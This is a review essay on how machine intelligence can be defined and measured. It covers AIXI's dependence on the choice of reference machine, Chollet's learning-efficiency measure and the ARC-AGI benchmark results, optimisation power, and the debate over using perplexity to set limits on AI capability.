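Leike and Hutter proved that this effect has almost no limit. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action sends it permanently to either "heaven", where it gets the full reward, or "hell", where it gets nothing. The agent has no way to know which action leads where. For any version of AIXI, they can choose a reference machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

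They can also keep the measure fixed and change the machine that AIXI uses for its own predictions. With one such machine, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to hell, so it follows the routine as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so. If the routine is bad enough, AIXI scores close to the minimum. And any computable routine, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum when measured with some reference machine.

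Legg and Hutter anticipated a milder version of this problem. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and hoped that someone would identify the simplest or most natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but report that the main attempt to define a natural one failed. Requiring a short translator to some agreed machine doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the agreed machine, and the requirement doesn't exclude all the bad ones. One of the rigged machines can run any program for the ordinary machine with only about ten extra bits, yet AIXI using that rigged machine sticks to the routine whenever the routine's expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum.

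*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes the result to suggest that complexity and objective performance may be uncorrelated. This goes further than the theorems, which prove that bad reference machines exist but leave open how ordinary ones behave. Leike and Hutter show that we can't rank agents by a more cautious standard, on which one agent is smarter than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any two agents that act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Any ranking by success therefore depends on a judgement about which environments matter most, and in universal intelligence that judgement is made by choosing the reference machine.

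### Whether anyone can calculate the score

No program can calculate K in every case. Proving that a 50-bit program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of these may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will eventually print the right answer.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check for only some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by generating random programs, using each as an environment and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

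*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a solution to both uncomputability and the arbitrary choice of machine. Its test replaces K with a measure that also counts running time. For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. The reference machine is a large language model, an AI system that predicts text. A description takes fewer bits if the model gives it a higher probability, so "the kings and queens of England" specifies a long list in few bits. When twelve AI models had to continue sequences, they succeeded less often on items that took more bits (correlation −0.79).

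This is good evidence that the number of bits rises with difficulty for current AI. But using a language model brings into the measure the human culture that Legg and Hutter had tried to keep out. A pattern is simple on this test if it is simple for a model trained on human writing. The test-takers also only continue sequences, whereas the agents in Legg and Hutter's environments have to act, and their actions affect what happens to them next.

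Another objection is that universal intelligence is impossible in principle. Under the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, there are four sequences of two binary digits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Predicting that the second digit will match the first is right for two of them, and so is predicting that it will differ. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not weight all environments equally. If 00 and 11 have weights of 0.3 each, and 01 and 10 have weights of 0.2 each, predicting a match scores 0.6 and predicting a difference scores 0.4.

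The reply is correct, but it depends entirely on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weighting. Legg and Hutter can point out that preferring simple explanations has served people well in the world they know. This supports giving simple environments some extra weight, but it doesn't justify halving the weight for each additional bit of complexity.

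### Where the rewards come from

Unlike a game of chess, the universe has no built-in score. Legg and Hutter admit that reward is an interpretation of events, and that people do this interpreting internally, as when someone feels pain on touching a hot stove. They still treat reward as coming from the environment, because an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

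Anyone scoring a person or a machine in real life therefore has to decide what counts as a reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticises reward-based definitions because external rewards are hard to specify precisely and because they bias the intuitive idea of intelligence towards selfish and short-sighted behaviour. One alternative is to assume an internal reward, such as minimising surprise. According to the paper, researchers could use such a reward to explain an agent's behaviour but could not measure it directly.

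In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) proposes deriving the reward from the environment itself, with no outside judgement about what is good. The reward depends on which resource the user of the measure chooses, such as program length, execution time or energy. If the resource is the number of actions, a computer can calculate the measure quickly. If it is program length, the measure is uncomputable without outside help, as K is. McCane also divides intelligence into how close an agent comes to the best possible performance and how quickly it improves with experience.

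This removes the need for an outside reward, but the resource must still be chosen, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two agents. A standard reward also ignores the agent's own goals. An agent that skilfully pursued other goals could score badly, which fits poorly with a definition based on achieving goals.

### Optimisation power

Another approach starts from the agent's own preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes ranking all possible outcomes by those preferences, then finding what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. Optimisation power, measured in bits, is the number of times one must halve the full range to reach that share. A result among the best 3 of 1,000 equally likely outcomes represents about 8.4 bits, a one-in-a-million result about 20, and a one-in-a-trillion result about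 40.

The calculation needs only an order of preference, not a reward. It can be used to recognise minds as well as compare them, because an outcome that is very unlikely by chance and ranks high in some plausible order of preference is evidence that something was aiming at it. Its natural zero is the worst possible outcome, although an agent that acts blindly will usually score somewhat above zero.

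But the number of bits depends on how one counts outcomes. Winning a lottery with 8 million tickets counts as about 23 bits if every ticket is an outcome, but only 1 bit if the outcomes are "win" and "lose". This is similar to the problem of the reference machine. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. Suppose the task is to print 100 binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two of the 2^100 possible strings qualify, so success counts as 99 bits, yet a one-line program can do it. Yudkowsky answers that the task looks easy only to a mind that sees the short program at once. Deep Blue's programmers solved the problem of playing chess in one long effort, while the machine has to search for good moves in every game. He concludes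 that how impressive a solution seems to people is more complicated and depends on how people search.

### Intelligence, wealth and power

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not just as optimization power measured in bits. "Cross-domain" rules out a system like Deep Blue, which achieves results only in chess. "Efficient" means that the resources an agent uses count against it. Without this requirement, natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers, although it needed billions of years to produce its designs.

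In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Wealth and power also work in many domains, so only the word "efficient" can distinguish them from intelligence.

In simple cases it does. If two people build the same house and one spends five times as much, their results are worth the same number of bits, and the one who spent less is more efficient. Spending more on blind attempts also adds few bits. A million random attempts will typically produce a one-in-a-million result, worth about 20 bits, and getting another 20 bits takes a million times as many attempts.

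Power is harder to discount. A king can bring about a very unlikely outcome, such as a new palace, just by ordering it. He looks extremely efficient unless his authority counts as a resource, and it is hard to say how much of it he used. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the skill of its engineers. By this reasoning, the architects and builders did most of the optimising and the king did little. But people outsource much of their thinking, for instance when they look something up in a book, and it isn't obvious where their own intelligence stops.

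Dividing bits by resources also gives strange results. A mind that gets 40 bits from 10 units of computing scores 4 per unit, and one that gets 80 bits from 40 units scores only 2, although the second reaches outcomes that the first never does. Legg and Hutter left computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was only a rough way to account for resources, and that we might only be able to compare minds with the same resources.

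Comparing agents with equal resources is a better test than using a ratio. If a king and a carpenter each arrive in a strange city with $1,000 and no connections, the one who does better has an advantage that doesn't come from money or office. Under universal intelligence, all agents likewise start in the same position in each environment. The test works well for people, who can gain or lose a fortune and remain who they are. It is less clear what to equalise for a machine, since taking away its processors or memory changes the mind itself. It is also unclear whether to equalise training. The AI researcher François Chollet has criticised measures of skill because developers can raise skill by adding training data.

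### Hanson's objection about "betterness"

Good's argument that smart machines would design still smarter ones assumes that a designer can improve intelligence as a whole. Hanson doubts this. People have learned to bake better bread and build better bridges, but nobody expects to find a general theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once. Hanson considers a comprehensive theory of intelligence much the same. He thinks such a theory might exist but is unlikely to add great power. If he is right, intelligence is a name for many separate skills, and each would need its own improvements.

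Critics replied that the comparison is unfair. Improving bread and improving bridges share no mechanism, but solving different problems draws on common processes such as memory and learning, so improving these processes would help with many tasks. They added that designers wouldn't need a general theory. Designers could change a program, test it on varied problems and keep the changes that helped, much faster than evolution could alter a brain.

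AIXI offers some support for Hanson, because it is as general a theory of intelligence as anyone has written down and nobody can run it. The recent history of AI supports his critics. Genewein and colleagues report that, at least over a limited range, researchers have been able to predict how AI capabilities improve with more computing power. Increasing this one input has raised performance on many tasks, even though no one has a complete theory of why. Intelligence can therefore be improvable in this broad sense without being a single thing. The gains have been uneven, however, and have depended on ever larger investments and many small technical advances.

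### Vinding's objection about tools and culture

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), the writer Magnus Vinding disputes that the success of humans compared with other animals shows how much intelligence matters for achieving goals. He argues that a clever head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. Humans developed the tools that keep lions at a distance over many generations, by combining intelligence with upright walking, speech, skilful hands and the ability to absorb culture. Vinding regards the brain's abilities as tools too, and says it is "tools all the way down". He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless activities, and observes that nobody expects GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level.

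Vinding was responding to a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, which contains several arguments on the other side. One is that a species may need a certain level of intelligence before it can benefit from culture, and that humans passed this threshold while chimpanzees did not. Another is that the mathematician John von Neumann accomplished far more than someone with an average brain could have. A third is posed as a question about whether lions would defeat people in a world full of tools made for lions. The question is meant to sound absurd, because using tools well is a large part of what cognitive ability is for.

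Vinding answers that lions with strong armour might have killed many early humans. He grants that von Neumann was a mathematical genius but doubts that this would have helped him take over the world, a goal for which a politician's abilities might be more useful.

Von Neumann had much the same culture and tools as the people he is compared with, so his example is evidence that differences between brains matter. Human brains have probably changed little in ten thousand years, yet what people can do has changed enormously, which suggests that culture and tools matter too. Both can be true if tools multiply what a mind can do. Baumann and Gloor discuss this possibility and the worry that an advanced society gives a smarter agent more to work with. Vinding replies that everyone else in such a society would also have better tools.

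Any claim that a machine is smarter than people must specify which tools the people have. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology and education keep raising human performance, and that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. To keep the standard fixed, they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. The same experts with the AI systems of 2026 would be much harder to beat.

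## Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring a machine's intelligence by its skill, because developers can give it skill without making it more intelligent. In people, playing chess well is evidence of intelligence because nobody is born knowing the game, and whoever managed to learn it could have learned many other things in the same way. A machine can acquire the skill in other ways, and Chollet describes two.

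One is built-in knowledge. Chollet's extreme case is Deep Blue, which consists entirely of what its engineers wrote into it. The other is training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handle any new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With enough recordings, such a program would play almost any video game well, but it could only copy. In both cases Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineers, and he thinks the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

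### The parts of the definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure also takes account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

The scope is the set of tasks used for the comparison, with a value attached to each. Chollet considers this choice subjective and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people do well at many sports, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Chollet recommends human tasks as the scope because they are the only ones we know how to assess.

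Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose a learner is shown two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, that rule fails. A learner who remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Universal intelligence rewards a preference for simple hypotheses, but Chollet points out that the simplest rule for past cases may discard information that future cases require.

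Priors are the part of the solution that the learner has before it starts. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives during practice, measured by what a perfect learner would have extracted from each example. Repetition therefore costs nothing to a learner who has already understood, but it counts against one who needs it. For a single task, Chollet combines these quantities roughly as follows, and then averages over the scope:

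value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners start with 200 of those bits, and each practice example contains about 80 more. The fast learner absorbs all 80 and succeeds after 10 examples, while the slow one absorbs less than a tenth of a bit from each and needs 10,000. A third learner also needs only 10 examples, but its makers gave it 900 of the 1,000 bits. All three reach the same skill, with value and skill both set at 1.

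| Learner | Examples | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 10,000 | 0.2 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Prepared | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

The fast learner is about 800 times as intelligent as the slow one on this task. It is also at least five times as intelligent as the prepared learner, although neither a test of skill nor a count of examples would show a difference between them. The prepared learner scores lower both because its priors are large and because they leave it little to generalise.

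### Holding priors fixed

These quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet therefore designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1), to try to keep priors equal across test-takers instead of measuring them. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule is to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle, and another is to pick out the shape that appears most often.

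The puzzles draw on knowledge of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry, which humans are born with according to one theory in developmental psychology. Chollet left out language, arrows and anything else that people learn from their culture. He wrote most of the 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them private, so that developers could not solve them first and program in the answers. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. No machine learning method of 2019 could make much progress on them.

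Chollet listed the test's weaknesses himself. Psychologists were unsure which knowledge is innate, he had not quantified the puzzles' generalisation difficulty, and nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else.

### Scores on three versions

Machines can now solve many of the original puzzles cheaply. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The network solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, but only 7 per cent in the second.

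ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the puzzles harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition, says the best entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54 per cent for a system from the company Poetiq, at $30 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry a year later solved 91.25 per cent of the private puzzles.

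ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players have to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take when they first play the game, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the best verified score as 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

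By September the benchmark had almost fallen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model. In the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000. With an adapter that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000 and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In the standard set-up, setting Astra to reason harder made the run cheaper, because it wasted fewer moves. Later models show the same gap between set-ups:

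| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up in December, at 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### General ability or effort on the test

Many of the competition results depend heavily on effort spent on the particular test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many separate design and training choices rather than to any single component. By Chollet's reasoning, the engineer deserves part of the credit. General-purpose models may also have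 been trained on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) mentions models that used the tests' colour code correctly without being given it. Keeping puzzles private prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on hundreds of similar ones.

Astra's result is harder to dismiss, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the last 37 points to the software around the model. That software mostly lets the model remember its own reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.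 No leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. Memory of this kind is useful for almost any long task. Zeng and colleagues' software gives more specific help by making a model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them, so part of the method comes from the designers.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how efficiently a model has learned over its whole history. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Large language models have read far more than any person before they see their first game. Chollet's formula would count anything relevant in that reading as priors, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions in the game. For this reason, Vakde, whose small network learns from ARC puzzles alone, considers data efficiency on ARC an unsolved problem.

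Chollet also speculated that a system which solved ARC at the human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. The evidence so far is mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think recent mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, relied on the same abilities to plan, remember and explore. Results on ARC's third version are good evidence that the best models quickly learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence about work where success is harder to recognise.

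### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity (The Free Press Journal, *"It's Soon"*, October 2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and much of what he used was already available in 1911, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the observation that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

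The cut-off date limits the system's experience, as the small number of examples does in ARC. The generalisation difficulty is very high, because Newton's simpler theory fitted nearly all measurements of gravity at the time. A system that passed could not have copied the answer, provided its developers kept out all later knowledge.

That condition is hard to meet. A single modern footnote in an old physics text might reveal the theory. The developers also know the answer, and could unintentionally steer the system towards it through their choice of training methods or questions. Chollet wants test tasks to be unknown to the developers as well as to the system, which is impossible for a famous discovery. A failure would be hard to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. And one success would cover only one task in a very wide scope.

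### Counting priors across different minds

Chollet admits that fully measuring a system's priors would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. That restriction works for two people, and perhaps for a person and a machine built to start from the same basic knowledge. But it rules out many of the comparisons that matter for minds far above the human level, which may start with knowledge quite unlike a human infant's.

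Even for one mind, it is unclear what belongs on the list of priors. Chollet separates knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from built-in assumptions about how to learn, which he regards as intelligence itself. He concedes that the line is subjective. The brain's navigation system, for example, could fall on either side. If the fast learner's 200 bits were a system like this and did not count as priors, its result would rise from 0.5 to about 0.63 without any change in the learner.

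AI developers face the same choice. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. Hand-written detectors for basic knowledge of the kind ARC assumes guide the program's search. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Chollet encourages developers to build in this knowledge, but a hand-written detector also contains its author's ideas about which patterns are worth looking for, and there is no agreed way to subtract those.

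### The slow learner who knows everything

Another objection is that efficiency in learning leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue that discusses Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

A machine that needed a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn anything, but had been given a million times as many, could be better than everyone at medicine, law and physics. Chollet's formula would give it a low score, although most people who dealt with it would call it brilliant. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a real example. OpenAI reports that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, while it was failing at simple puzzle games.

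Chollet can reply that stored knowledge only helps with what resembles the past, so the slow machine would be helpless in a truly new situation. This reply gets weaker as the machine's knowledge grows, because fewer situations are new to it and it can handle many of the rest by combining old ideas. Skills are the better measure of what a machine can do today, while efficiency matters more for predicting how it will cope when conditions change. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the one true definition.

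### How much smarter a learner can be

Under this definition, a smarter mind reaches the same skill from less information. Unlike IQ, the measure allows ratios, because having no priors and no experience would be a true zero. "Twice as efficient" has a clear meaning once people agree on the tasks, the level of skill and what counts as a prior. Chollet sees no reason to think human efficiency is the maximum, and he would also count wider scope as a way to exceed human intelligence.

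But learning efficiency has a maximum. The fast learner in the example already extracts everything its ten examples contain, so no mind with the same priors could do better from them. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limit. If people need 40 actions to finish a level and the shortest solution takes 20, no player can be more than twice as efficient as people on that level.

In some tasks the limit is severe. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time. In 100 tosses, the bias adds one head on average, while chance typically moves the count by about five. No mind can reliably tell from those tosses which coin it is. Being right 39 times out of 40 takes about 40,000 tosses, whether the investigator is a child with a calculator or a superintelligence. A cleverer investigator might weigh the coin or examine its edges, but that means getting better data, which also have a limit. How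 far a mind can surpass people at learning therefore depends on how much of the available information people fail to use. People can use nearly all the information in the coin tosses, but in 1911 most physicists had much the same evidence about gravity as Einstein and did not find his theory.

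## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Chollet's measure requires a list of what a learner knew before it started, and nobody can draw one up for a model trained on much of the internet. A prediction test doesn't require this list. Two systems receive the same unfamiliar text, and before each word, each system assigns a probability to every possible next word. The better predictor assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. According to an old idea in computer science, it is also the more intelligent system, because predicting well requires whatever knowledge and reasoning the text involves.

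### The cost of a word in bits

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a code can use short strings of bits for likely words and long strings for unlikely ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/16, that word takes 4 bits. If it gives "gravel" a probability of 1/65,536, that word would take 16 bits. Anyone who runs the same model gets the same probabilities and can turn the bits back into words.

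The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can compress data into fewer bits, on average, than one based on the data's true probabilities. Improving a model's predictions therefore makes the compressed file smaller, until the predictions match those probabilities.

Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next piece of text, on average. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next, drop the minus sign and average the results. This equals the average number of bits per word, converted to a unit in which 1 bit is about 0.69. If "really" takes 3 bits and "like" takes 1, the three predicted words of Raschka's sentence take 8 bits together, and the log-perplexity is about 1.85. With "gravel" at the end, they take 20 bits, and the log-perplexity is about 4.62. Perplexity is the number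 of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict, which is about 6 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Language models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, consists of lowering its log-perplexity on an enormous body of text, so developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss". They then measure it on held-out text, which the model has not seen, so that memorising the training text doesn't help.

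### From compression to intelligence

The case for equating prediction with intelligence starts from the knowledge and reasoning needed to predict difficult text. Suppose a page reads "317 × 46 =". A reader who can't multiply, but knows that the answer has five digits, has 90,000 numbers to choose from, so encoding the answer takes about 16 bits. A reader who can multiply expects 14,582 and needs almost no bits. Similarly, a reader who knows chess needs fewer bits for a page of chess moves, and one who knows chemistry needs fewer for a laboratory report. The average number of bits needed across many texts could therefore reflect every kind of knowledge and reasoning that people write down.

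In 1951, Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. The estimate is lower because readers can predict many letters from what they know about spelling, grammar and the subject.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, predicts by favouring short programs that fit its observations. In 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. The rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so entrants can't hide the text inside the program. Log-perplexity leaves out the size of the model, which can take up far more space than the test text. Those who use it today rely on the claim that a model which predicts unseen text well has learned something general, which is a weaker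 claim than Hutter's.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured the number of bits per character that about 30 public language models needed to compress text, and compared it with each model's average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas, so models that compressed better almost always scored higher. But the models were all built in much the same way and had only been through pretraining, so the correlation may not hold for other minds, or even for the same models after more training.

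### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor. He proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had privately tracked perplexity since at least 2019. Starting with GPT-3.5, the company measured it on internal code that it kept out of training.

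overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, which convert as follows:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next large advances | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 |

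The model at 0.76 would compress OpenAI's code into a file 23 per cent smaller than GPT-3.5 would. For a model in the last row, the next token would be, on average, about as uncertain as a coin toss.

The measure has advantages for minds above the human level. It doesn't require people to write hard enough questions, which becomes difficult once models can solve everything their examiners think of. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing power would miss.

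Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people. According to Constantin, they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They gave no number for the first limit, but wanted it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They said limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

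The comparison with IQ is loose. Unlike an IQ score, a model's log-perplexity on a fixed text doesn't depend on who else takes the test. But psychologists had spent decades checking whether IQ scores predicted people's success at other things before anyone thought of using log-perplexity to set limits.

### The fall in 2026

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

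The faster rate comes from about nine months of models at one company and may have an ordinary explanation. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Brockman described the model released around the time the rate increased as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the faster rate is a poor guide to 2027. gw doesn't claim to know that it was, but considers this the default explanation unless a better one is found.

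The measurement may also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model needs 1,000 bits to encode a file. That averages 1 bit per token if the file is split into 1,000 tokens, but 1.25 if it is split into 800 longer ones. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, a model could score worse after the change without predicting any worse. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

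Two indexes of AI capability also don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Log-perplexity doesn't measure that skill, so it can change independently of measures that do. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

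### Similar loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for outputs that succeed, such as a correct solution or a working program.

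oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but the strongest scores 22 points higher than the weakest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for defining intelligence by loss, because it predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

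Part of the reason is that o1 and o3 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki has said that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities before any reasoning, which is like grading a mathematician on the first answer that comes to mind. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A definition based on loss alone would make them about equally intelligent.

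Pachocki could accept that if later methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, GPT-4o and o1 may be equally intelligent, with o1 making better use of that intelligence. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. We make a similar distinction when we call a child with no schooling bright. But a limit meant to keep AI under human control has to address what models can do, and GPT-4o could do much less than o1.

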